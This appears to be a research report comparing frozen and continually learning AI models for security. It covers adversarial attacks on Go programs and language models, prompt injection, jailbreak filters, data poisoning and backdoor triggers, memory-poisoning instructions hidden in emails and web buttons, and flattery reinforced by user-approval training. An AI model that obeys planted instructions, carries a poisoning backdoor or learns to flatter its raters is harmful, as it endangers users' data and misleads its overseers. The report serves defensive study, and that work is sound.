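Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model with special training might escape these trends, because exam scores capture little of what such training adds. The Go attacker is the obvious precedent. Wallace and colleagues' attacking model, GPT-Red, is a partial test for language models. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and was then trained very heavily to attack, but fewer than 4% of its attempts on the newer GPT-5.6 succeeded in one set of tests. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so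 the result reflects that preparation as well as the gap in ability.

A frozen model also falls behind as attackers get better. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash could hijack another copy of Flash in 27 scenarios. Google released Gemini 4 Argon six weeks after Flash, and agents running on Argon could hijack the same, unchanged Flash model in 66 scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise companies to retest their deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger downloadable model.

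### What overseers gain

Overseers can make repeated attempts too, and a frozen model lets them look for failures in the same weights that customers use. If they find one, the developer can reproduce it, work out the cause and check whether a fix works. Wu independently confirmed both of KataGo's weaknesses, and other people did the same for the loop attack, because they could all run the same network.

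In the public contest, participants searched for attacks on behalf of overseers. Its sponsors included AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute. Companies that took part received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received all the attacks. The prizes totalled $40,000, or less than $5 for each successful attack, not counting the cost of staff and computing.

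Overseers benefit most if they search for attacks before outsiders do. A developer has the model before anyone else and can use its strongest model as the attacker. OpenAI trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, with roughly as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent flagship model. GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 before release. GPT-5.6 still resisted only a little over half of the attacks in the hardest set that OpenAI had kept out of training. But outsiders who start searching on release day now have to find a weakness that GPT-Red missed or that training failed to fix.

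Better access can partly make up for lower ability. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Argon when Argon's reasoning was hidden, but succeeded in 8 of 100 scenarios when they could read it. Developers can see a model's full reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers. GPT-Red often also saw the probability of each token in the target's output. A weak overseer inside the company, or an outside evaluator with the same access, may therefore find exploits that an equally weak attacker without that access would not.

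Small evaluators are more likely to miss rare exploits because they can make fewer tries. Suppose one try in 10,000 would reveal an exploit. A developer that makes 100,000 tries before release has only a 0.005% chance of missing it, while an institute that makes 2,000 tries has an 82% chance. Attackers may have months to make the tries that the institute didn't. They also need only one exploit, whereas overseers would ideally find all of them.

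Weak testing can also give false reassurance. An evaluator who attacked Gemini 4 Argon only with the Flash models would have reported a perfect score. An exploit found in a frozen model keeps working until the developer changes something, but a failure to find exploits becomes weaker evidence of safety as stronger attackers appear. Overseers therefore have to keep searching after release, though if the model is frozen they can at least continue where they stopped.

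Finding an exploit first helps little unless the developer can fix it. OpenAI put its improvements into a new model, so customers who stayed with GPT-5.5 did not get them. A filter around an old model can protect those customers without changing the model's weights, but the filter needs thorough testing too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and all of them failed once the attackers could adapt. If a model is downloadable, its developer also can't make anyone replace an old copy.

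Freezing therefore helps overseers more than attackers when the developer searches hard for weaknesses before release, uses attackers at least as strong as those the public will have, and can quickly replace or protect the system customers use. A company with a closed model can meet all three conditions if it will spend the money and retire vulnerable snapshots early. KataGo's developers met none of them. Fortunately, the first people known to have searched it seriously for weaknesses were researchers, who gave Wu their game records for use in training.

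## Does a system that keeps learning close its exploits?

If a model's weights change every few hours, an exploit found in the morning might stop working by the evening, or it might survive hundreds of updates. Simple arithmetic helps separate the benefit of updating often from the benefit of changing what the exploit depends on.

Suppose an attacker makes r attempts an hour, each with a chance p of revealing an exploit. Finding one then takes 1/(pr) hours on average, or 100 hours if p = 0.00001 and r = 1,000. The developer changes the weights every τ hours, and an exploit survives each change with probability s. If τ is 2,160 hours (90 days), the attacker has about 2,060 hours left to use the exploit before the weights change.

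Now suppose that the weights change every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes do, and that each change breaks every exploit (s = 0). The attacker can make 5,000 attempts on each version, and the chance that at least one of them works is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5000 ≈ 4.9%

Over 90 days the attacker would still find about 21 exploits, but each would work for only two or three hours, for a total of about 53 hours.

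Most updates probably won't be that thorough. When some exploits survive, the average exploit lasts roughly τ/(1 − s) hours, so a small change in s can greatly change how long exploits last.

| Deployment | How long an exploit works | Share of the time the attacker has one |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen for 90 days | 2,060 hours | 95% |
| Changed every five hours, s = 0 | 2.5 hours | 2% |
| Changed every five hours, s = 0.95 | 100 hours | 50% |
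| Changed every five hours, s = 0.99 | 500 hours | 83% |

The last column assumes that the attacker starts searching again as soon as an exploit stops working.

Lowering s, the chance that an exploit survives an update, from 0.99 to 0.95 shortens the exploit's life as much as updating every hour instead of every five. Faster updating may shorten it less than the formula suggests, because a smaller update probably breaks fewer exploits. Suppose a developer saves up a week of five-hour updates, each with s = 0.99, and releases them together. An exploit survives the weekly release with probability 0.99^34, or about 71%. Since the attacker finds it partway through a week, it lasts about 500 hours on average, the same as if each update had been released separately. More frequent updates therefore help only if they make the relevant behaviour change faster overall.

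This model makes the developer's task look too easy in some ways. Its attacker starts searching from scratch after every update, although an attacker who loses an exploit may only need to adjust it. The model also leaves out the possibility that updates create exploits. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity text could make a model easier to attack than the original, while its general abilities stayed about the same. New releases can also be easier to attack. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.2% on its successor, Fable 5.1.

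### Do exploits survive ordinary updates?

The evidence on s for language models is patchy. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with very little adjustment, but did not measure how often. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within one family. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on several GPT versions, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A new release therefore seems to weaken many old attacks without stopping them all.

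Those releases were months apart, and their developers had done more safety training in between. A five-hour update changes much less, so its s is probably closer to 1. The nearest parallel may be *One Leak Away* (2025), which found that attacks made for one fine-tuned version of a Llama model worked moderately well on versions fine-tuned for other tasks.

### Three defences in Go

Go provides better figures. People can easily teach a novice to avoid the loop attack that beat KataGo, so a program that already plays better than any human ought to be able to learn this as well. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways of teaching it in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

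The simplest defense was to train on examples of the attack. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, has started a small share of KataGo's training games against itself from positions taken from the loop attack. The share grew from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more versions of the trick. After a year of this, KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a new version of that attacker, which the researchers trained against the newer networks, won 65% of its games against them at 4,096 visits per move.

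In another exploit, which didn't involve loops, the attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training. By May, the loop attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker lost all 200 of its games. The researchers then trained an older loop attacker for another 293 GPU-days against the May network, and it won 75% of games with another version of the loop.

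For their next defence, they repeated this contest nine times, beginning with a KataGo network from 2022. In each round they trained the defender against the latest attacker until the defender's results stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new defender. About 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had trained against, but the attacker from the last round, which it had not trained against, won 59% of their games.

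The third defence was a different kind of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested this might make large loops hard to judge. So the researchers trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate any two points on the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but it had the same weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

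| Defence | Older attacker's win rate | New attacker's, 4,096 visits | New attacker's, 65,536 visits | New attacker's compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, to December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Attack positions, to May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% | 467% |

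The compute figures include the training an attacker inherited from earlier versions, which is why the attacker's figure in the last row is so high. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, while its attacker started from a program that had already had 2,223, and adapting the attacker to the transformer took about 409 more.

Closing a known exploit took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defender needed 282 GPU-days of training and the attackers needed 5,114, or 18 times as much. But the list of attacks kept growing, which makes these numbers less encouraging than they would be if the list were short. The networks had to learn each variation of the loop attack more or less separately, even though the variations hardly differ to a human player, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the rest.

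The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker that had never met the defender's intermediate versions won 81% of games against the final version at 512 visits, with 5% as much compute, but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. The hardened network was also a weaker player, losing 66% of its games against the undefended one.

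### A defender that never stopped training

KataGo is also a rare example of a strong system that has kept learning in public for years. Its current training run began in November 2020 on volunteers' computers. By spring 2026, 1,376 people had contributed nearly 93 million training games, and the project had uploaded 940 networks, or about one every two days. About two years of this training had not removed the weakness to the loop attack by the time researchers revealed it.

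KataGo's later history allows a comparison between ordinary updates and targeted ones. The loop attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained in late 2023 could beat every KataGo network of the same design going back to March of that year. It kept winning until Wu added positions from the attacker's games to KataGo's training, and then its win rate fell sharply. So this exploit kept working through about 11 months of updates, even though they included training on the original loop attack. In the model above, s was close to 1 until the updates addressed this version of the exploit.

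Self-play may be a poor way to find such flaws. If KataGo misjudges a loop, the copy it plays against misjudges it too and never exploits the mistake. KataGo can then play millions of games without the flaw showing in the results. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the flaw, having ruled out the convolutional network.

The same experiment tested whether an attacker can learn against an opponent that keeps changing. The researchers switched the attacker to newer KataGo networks as they came out, using 17 released between August and December 2023. What it learned from one network carried over to the next. Its training took 1,098 GPU-days, compared with 293 for the attacker that trained only against the May 2024 network. Changing opponents may therefore have slowed the training, although the researchers mostly blame the long training schedule and an unlucky choice of loop.

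The project has since released larger networks and, in March 2026, a strong model trained with a new optimisation method. Its log contains no report that the loop weakness has gone. Tseng and colleagues also suggest a defence they did not try, in which the defender updates itself while an attacker is still learning to beat it. The defender would have to notice the attempt, which is much easier in a Go game it has just lost than in a conversation that looks ordinary.

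### Filters that learn around a frozen model

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested filters that adapt to new jailbreaks, using GPT-4o and two small downloadable models. They kept the models frozen and retrained only the filter, Llama Guard 2, which screened each request before it reached the model.

The method began with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. Another language model wrote 1,000 variations on each kind, applying the same trick to different harmful requests. The researchers trained the filter on these variations along with harmless conversations, and adjusted its threshold so that it would not simply refuse more of everything. After retraining, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average without the variations and 1.3% with the full set.

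The retrained filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions that it had not seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. For example, if the original attack hid a request in a simple letter-substitution code, the altered one used Morse code. Pattern-matching rules written by a language model also did well on the original attacks, but noticeably worse on the altered ones.

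These are impressive results from so few examples, but the researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, and nobody studied the new filter to find a way around it. The method also depends on someone noticing that an attack has worked. If a provider recognises one misuse in 100, an attacker can expect about 100 uses before retraining starts, however quick the retraining is. That may be tolerable for insults or spam, but Peng and colleagues warn against relying on this method alone where a single answer could do great harm.

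Filters need retraining even if the model they protect never changes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests covering ten months of 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week reduced its overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3% when it was allowed to block one harmless request in 1,000. The detector trained on its own judgements, so no one had to label the later examples.

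Self-labelling works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that doesn't recognise a new type of jailbreak will label it harmless and then train on that mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second check. When the model gave a harmful answer, their software removed the harmful question from the user's message and put the remaining text around ten other harmful questions. If the model answered many of those too, the text was probably a general-purpose jailbreak. This check missed more familiar attacks than the retrained detector did, but it caught some entirely new ones. As in the earlier study, the attackers were not trying to get past this particular detector.

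Companies have adopted the general idea. In 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response among the protections in its ASL-3 standard, which it applies to models that might help people make dangerous weapons. Anthropic also says it may change the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 as it learns from real use. So a customer can have a model with fixed weights whose safeguards keep adapting.

Fixing some flaws takes more than another batch of training examples. British and American government testers found that a false claim of human review could get text past one of Anthropic's early filters, and Anthropic patched it. The testers also found a way of encoding harmful conversations that the filters couldn't detect, and Anthropic responded by redesigning its safeguards rather than just blocking that exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a later generation that judges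 each reply together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the previous filters looked at replies in isolation. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That result doesn't rule out attacks that get answers to only some of the questions, or less detailed answers.

Anyone who can query a new filter can search again for a way past it. Most of the fixed defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had almost no successful attacks against them in their original evaluations. *AutoDojo* (2026) makes the same point about detectors that developers retrain, since an automated attacker can repeat its search against the latest one. The most robust defences in its tests restricted where an agent could get the details of an action, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. For example, a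 rule might require the account number for a payment to come from the user and never from a web page. An attacker can't get around that rule by rewording the web page, so the defence has less need to keep learning.

### Attackers and defenders that train together

A developer can also let a model learn from attacks before release. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against several defending models, with both sides learning. GPT-Red earned a reward if its prompt injection worked, and a defender earned one if it ignored the injection and finished its task. GPT-Red's success rate fell whenever the defenders learned to resist one kind of attack, and recovered when GPT-Red found another.

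Training against an attacker that kept learning worked better than training against a fixed one. In a smaller experiment, defenders that faced a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust to unseen attacks. Later attackers were also better at beating nearly all of the defenders, old and new, so they had not forgotten their earlier attacks.

OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its predecessors in training every main model since GPT-5.2. One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitated the target's own reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's instructions as its own. In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of such attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 also resisted essentially all of the human-written attacks from the public contest described earlier. Wallace and colleagues still say that robustness "remains far from solved".

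A smaller study suggests that the protection can be uneven. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender together, focusing on attacks written in readable language. For a Qwen model, the success rate of one readable attack fell from 45% to 7%, while that of an attack that adds apparent gibberish fell from 62% to 25%. A rival training method did slightly better against the gibberish attack. The defender had improved most against the attacks it was trained on, much as KataGo had.

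None of this requires a deployed model to learn from its users. The contest takes place on the developer's computers, and customers receive a frozen model. The developer can still release new versions more often. In December 2025, OpenAI described an update to the agent in its Atlas web browser that included a newly trained model. The company made the update after its own automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved (Fortune, 2025).

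### Learning to please users

Continual learning in products usually has an aim other than closing exploits. Cursor, for example, trains on what its users accept, reject and complain about. If a developer includes examples of an exploit in the training and penalises the wrong response, the updates will tend to close it. Training on something else may remove the exploit by luck, leave it in place or make it worse, just as it can help or harm old skills.

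Training on user satisfaction can easily reinforce exploits. If someone tricks a coding model into writing malicious software, they keep the code and don't complain, so the exchange looks like a success, whereas a refusal would have drawn an annoyed reply. Prompt injection can also look like a success. If a hidden instruction makes an agent copy a customer's passwords while it fixes a bug, the customer sees that the bug is fixed and accepts the edit. Training on these reactions would correct exploits that users notice and dislike, such as one that makes the agent abandon its task, but would provide no signal against the others.

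A company in Cursor's position could combine the two kinds of learning. Its staff or an automated attacker would look for exploits, and engineers would add examples of them to the next batch along with the users' responses. These examples might need to be only a small share of the batch. *Adversarial policies in Go* puts KataGo's share at about 0.1% of its games at the start, and describes the result as partly successful. With a five-hour cycle, the company could correct the weights on the same day, while customers of a frozen model might wait two months for the next release. This is probably the best security argument for frequent updates, though a retrained filter could often block the exploit as quickly and would be easier to remove if it went wrong.

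The provider has to decide which conversations the system learns from, and attackers write some of them. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that attackers could make a rapid-response filter less reliable by inserting corrupted examples into its retraining data.

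## Can outsiders steer a system that learns from them?

When a system learns from use, its users write part of its training data. An attacker can put bad text or ratings where the system will learn from them, which is called data poisoning, without access to the developer's computers. If customers share the same weights, this can change the model for all of them, and the attacker doesn't need to be present when it fails. An exploit against a frozen model makes it fail in the attacker's own session and has to be repeated in the next one.

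A crude attack makes the model worse at everything, which the developer will probably notice. A more careful attack implants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase, so the model seems normal to anyone who doesn't use the trigger.

### What happened to Tay

People usually cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. CNN (2016) described Tay as a single central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it. In principle, then, one group of users could affect the replies everyone else got.

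It is unclear how much Tay learned from its users. If a user told it to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever came next, which a bot with frozen weights could also do. flyingpenguin's blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that users mostly made Tay copy them and did not teach it anything. It quotes The Verge, which searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies. But some were not, such as Tay's reply that the Holocaust was made up. Tay could have picked that up from users during the day or from the text Microsoft had trained it on beforehand.

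Microsoft blamed Tay's behavior on a "coordinated attack" and admitted a "critical oversight", but did not say what the oversight was (Fortune, 2016). Tay is good evidence that people will try to corrupt a public chatbot within hours, but it doesn't show much about how easily they can retrain one.

### A few hundred ratings

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the idea under controlled conditions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker is an ordinary user who can send prompts and rate the answers up or down, but can't write them. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a true statement and sometimes a false one, then rates the false one up. Later, the developer trains the model on all users' ratings. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small downloadable model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them from the attacker.

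They then questioned the model without the attacker's prompts, as any other user would. One planted claim was that an invented animal called a wag exists. The model chose this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the training and in up to 65% afterwards. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen nothing wrong.

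The attack worked much less well when the model had to answer in its own words. With 200 bad ratings, it went back to what it had known before, and even when 5,000 of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, it gave poisoned answers only 16% of the time. With computer code, however, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions after 200 bad ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding its knowledge with a new fact. If so, coding assistants such as Cursor's are more vulnerable than chatbots that answer factual questions, particularly since insecure code usually runs and honest users may accept it too.

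These results come from simulated ratings and models with about 7 billion weights, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the researchers could not test. The choice of training method may also matter a lot. Hillel and colleagues call the effect comparable under a second common method, but they report a figure of only 11% for that method on multiple-choice questions.

### Does more data dilute the poison?

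One malicious user can influence a model that learns from ratings, though developers have tended to assume that other users' ratings would prevent this. When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 malicious ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

A much larger experiment by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities supports the same conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more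 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern held when finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, were fine-tuned. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and it worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that training uses batches of B examples, and that each step moves the weights by η times the average push of the examples in the batch. If K poisoned examples all push in the same direction with strength g, their total effect over the whole of training is

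total push = K · (η / B) · g

The number of clean examples doesn't appear. More clean data means more training steps, but those steps undo the poison only if they push the model the other way, and they rarely do because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase. Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation for their ratings.

Larger batches weaken the effect of each example, unless the developer also takes larger steps. Cursor's very large batches probably protect it well against one user who submits bad data for an afternoon. They give less protection against someone who contributes to every update, because a five-hour cycle offers 144 opportunities in 30 days and the effects add up. Limiting how much any one account can contribute would help, though attackers can open more accounts.

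Souly and colleagues did not study live learning, and their results don't transfer to it directly. Their attacker wrote whole training documents, while users of a live system mostly supply prompts and reactions. The planted behaviours were simple, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive a developer's full safety training. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. A system that never stops training gets a lot of clean text, but its attackers can keep adding poisoned text, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

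Research papers from 2026 do not appear to report a real case of outsiders poisoning a model through live weight updates. This is only mildly reassuring, because few companies train models this way and a victim might not notice the attack or might not disclose it.

*Rapid Poison* provides the closest laboratory evidence, an attack on rapid-response filters. Each reported jailbreak becomes several training examples, so the attackers needed to corrupt only 18 reports to control about 1% of the data. They could then make the filter miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a theme of their choice. They could also make it block harmless requests. In one test, it blocked 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. The attack was on a downloadable filter, and a company's own version may be harder to corrupt, but attackers can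 also exploit a method that teaches a filter from a handful of examples.

### Poisoned notes

Frozen weights don't prevent any of this if the system has stored memory. Suppose an email contains a hidden sentence saying that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might save the sentence as the user's preference and leak every invoice from then on, long after the email has left its context window.

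*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such an instruction keeps working. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and did series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task had a fresh session, and one of five memory systems carried notes from one session to the next. The researchers planted an instruction in one thing the agent read in the first session and didn't intervene again. In a second round, they used wording that another AI model had refined for each memory system. The table shows how often the agent carried out the instruction in later sessions.

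| Memory system | Share of later tasks, plain wording | Share of later tasks, refined wording | Series with at least one success, plain | Series with at least one success, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21% | 44% | 46% | 71% |
| Graphiti | 8% | 9% | 25% | 30% |
| Letta | 15% | 46% | 17% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 8% | 21% | 15% | 40% |
| Memora | 20% | 30% | 39% | 67% |

Graphiti did best because its search results often left the instruction out. It didn't detect the attack, and it stored the instruction in nearly every series, but when the agent looked something up, it returned short facts about how things are related. Four of the five systems stored the plain instruction at least 97% of the time. Mem0, which uses a language model to pick out facts worth keeping, stored it 61% of the time.

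A fuller memory gave some protection. When the systems already held about 50 ordinary conversations, which competed with the planted instruction, the agent followed the instruction in at most about 5% of later tasks. It never did so with Letta, but with Memora it did so at least once in 45% of task series. A low rate per task can therefore add up to a high chance of some damage over weeks of work.

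Companies are already trying a mild form of this on the public. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 31 companies using 50 different prompts to try to plant advertising in AI assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt to write a summary and to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, some in health and finance.

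Microsoft counted the attempts but not how many succeeded. It says results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. But the attempts required almost no skill, because free software generates the buttons.

### Why one example at a time is harder to screen

A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's API normally uploads the whole dataset first, so the company can examine it before training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an attacker can feed bad examples to a continual learner one by one, which makes them much harder to detect.

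Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose a filter gives every example a suspicion score. Honest examples average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker's examples average 0.2 with the same spread. If the filter may reject only 1% of honest examples, its threshold must be 2.33, and it catches fewer than 2% of the attacker's. If the attacker uploads 400 such examples together, the average of their scores has a standard error of 1/√400 = 0.05, which puts the upload four standard errors above the honest average. A filter that judges uploads by their average score and rejects 1% of honest ones will catch this one about 95% of the time.

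If the same 400 examples arrive gradually among 100,000 genuine ones, they move the overall average by 0.0008, a quarter of a standard error, which is too small to notice. The developer can recover some of the lost statistical power by grouping examples by account or topic, and waiting longer between updates gives it more examples to group. A system that trains after every conversation loses most of this advantage.

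Some attacks would get through even if the developer examined every batch in full. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analyse a family of methods that limit how far each new batch of data can move the weights. After batch t, the new weights wₜ are the w that minimises

Lₜ(w) + ½ ‖w − wₜ₋₁‖²_H

Here Lₜ(w) is the average error on the new batch, and H sets how strongly the method keeps the new weights close to the old ones. A large H keeps poisoned data from changing the model but also prevents learning. Hu and Duan ask when some choice of H can guarantee that the model still approaches the best possible weights.

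| How many batches the attacker poisons | Size of each attack | Does it shift the data's average? | Can the model still learn reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No guarantee |
| A fixed number, however long learning goes on | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes |
| A constant share | Limited | No, it only adds noise | Yes |

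The top row is the most relevant to a public product. If programmers' ratings begin to favour a certain software library, the programmers may have switched to it, or its maker may be paying people to rate it up. The data could look identical in both cases, so a learner that ignored such shifts to block attacks would also ignore real changes in preference. Hu and Duan's attacker is stronger than an ordinary user, since it knows the model's current weights, and the proof covers only this family of methods. Still, attacks would be hard to distinguish from honest changes in any system that is supposed to keep up with its users.

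For stored memory, a filter can at least check what the system is about to save. This catches blunt attacks, but *MemPoison* (2026) found that such filters did much worse against attacks subtler than direct corruption, such as notes that become harmful only in combination or in a particular later situation. A developer could also forbid the agent to save instructions that come from web pages and emails. That would probably stop most of the attacks in MemoryDojo but make the agent somewhat less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories freely, but that this also gives attackers more openings.

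### Checks before each update

A developer who misses poisoned data may still catch its effect by testing the new weights before customers get them. Testing works well against vandalism. If an update made a model abusive like Tay, almost any test suite would reveal it.

Backdoors are harder to detect because the tester would have to guess the trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned behaved normally without it, even when given a similar-looking phrase, and did about as well on standard tests as models without a backdoor. A test for insecure code would have detected the change that Hillel and colleagues produced, but only if someone had thought to include one.

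*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes poisoning whose harmful effect stays hidden until someone fine-tunes the model again. That may never happen to a frozen model, but a continual learner trains again within hours. In principle, a poisoned update could pass its test and cause harm only after the next update, even if the data for that next update was clean. Researchers have not yet shown this in a live product.

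### Undoing the damage

Most assistants let users view and delete saved memories, although Microsoft doubts that many people would know to look. But deleting a bad note may not be enough. In MemoryDojo, agents that acted on a planted instruction often wrote new notes about what they had done, and these notes repeated the instruction. With A-MEM and the refined wording, of the later sessions that retrieved the planted instruction, 63% retrieved at least one of these new notes. Several notes that agree can also make a false instruction look like an established rule.

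The cleaner solution is to restore all the notes to their state before the attack, which is easy because the files are small. If the software also records which session wrote each note and which older notes that session had read, it can remove only the notes that trace back to the attack. Neither method recalls invoices the agent has already sent.

If the weights are poisoned, the developer has to restore an older checkpoint. If the poison entered ten days ago in a system that updates every five hours, the developer loses 48 updates. It can then repeat the training without the bad examples if it kept the data and knows which examples were bad. Alternatively, it can continue training on clean data, but Souly and colleagues saw backdoors fade only slowly and unevenly.

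Choosing the right checkpoint is difficult too. Hu and Duan point out that when an update moves the weights unusually far, the latest batch may be poisoned, or it may be clean data correcting a model that earlier batches had corrupted. They propose comparing the two most recent updates in a way that cancels out the influence of everything before them. Their proof covers attacks on a limited number of batches, so it would not cover an attacker who poisons a small share of every batch.

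Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend building in such controls from the start, with gates that decide when the system may adapt and circuit-breakers that pause learning or roll it back. But a circuit-breaker has to be triggered by a visible problem, and a well-made backdoor causes none until the attacker uses it. Restoring an old checkpoint also doesn't fix the original vulnerability, so the attacker can try again.

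### One customer, one learner

Giving each customer a separate learner is the most dependable protection against the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, but it does little against poisoned material that the customer's own learner reads. Each memory in MemoryDojo and in Microsoft's cases served a single user, and attackers reached it through emails, web pages and links. A large company's private learner would also read material from thousands of employees, suppliers and applicants, any of whom might want to influence it. If the company's agents share a memory, one agent's mistake can spread to the rest.

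Private learning also lets a malicious customer corrupt their own copy of the model, with no feedback from other users to counteract the changes. The provider can't rely on complaints to find such a copy, because the customer wants the changes.

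## Does a system that learns from its overseers learn to manipulate them?

Users can teach a system bad habits without meaning any harm. If a developer trains a system on users' approval, the training can reward flattery and mistakes that users don't notice, as well as good work.

A small difference in approval is enough. Let f be the share of a model's answers that flatter the user, and suppose that users approve of flattering answers at a rate a_F and of plain ones at a rate a_P. One update then changes f by roughly

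Δf ≈ η · f(1 − f) · (a_F − a_P)

where η sets the size of the update. If users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of plain ones, and η is 0.1, each update multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by about 1.01. A model that starts out flattering users in 5% of its answers will do so in half of them after about 295 updates, or two months at one update every five hours. The model needs no plan to win people over, because the formula contains only approval rates.

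The expression f(1 − f)(a_F − a_P) is the covariance between flattery and approval. A trait can therefore spread because it tends to accompany good work, even if users don't care about the trait itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. A response's chance of a reward depended only on its hidden quality, but quality was correlated with a trait. Over 2,000 updates, training made the trait more common too. For example, if confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, training a model to be right may also make it more confident when it is wrong.

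Frequent updates add to the problem. A model trained once on a fixed collection of ratings can learn only what people liked among the old answers. In a live loop, each version gives new kinds of answers, the same people rate them, and the next update builds on the ones they liked. This amounts to a search for weaknesses in the raters' judgment. The attacker that beat KataGo needed an opponent that stayed the same, and raters come close to that because their weakness for agreeable answers changes little in the five hours between updates.

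### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

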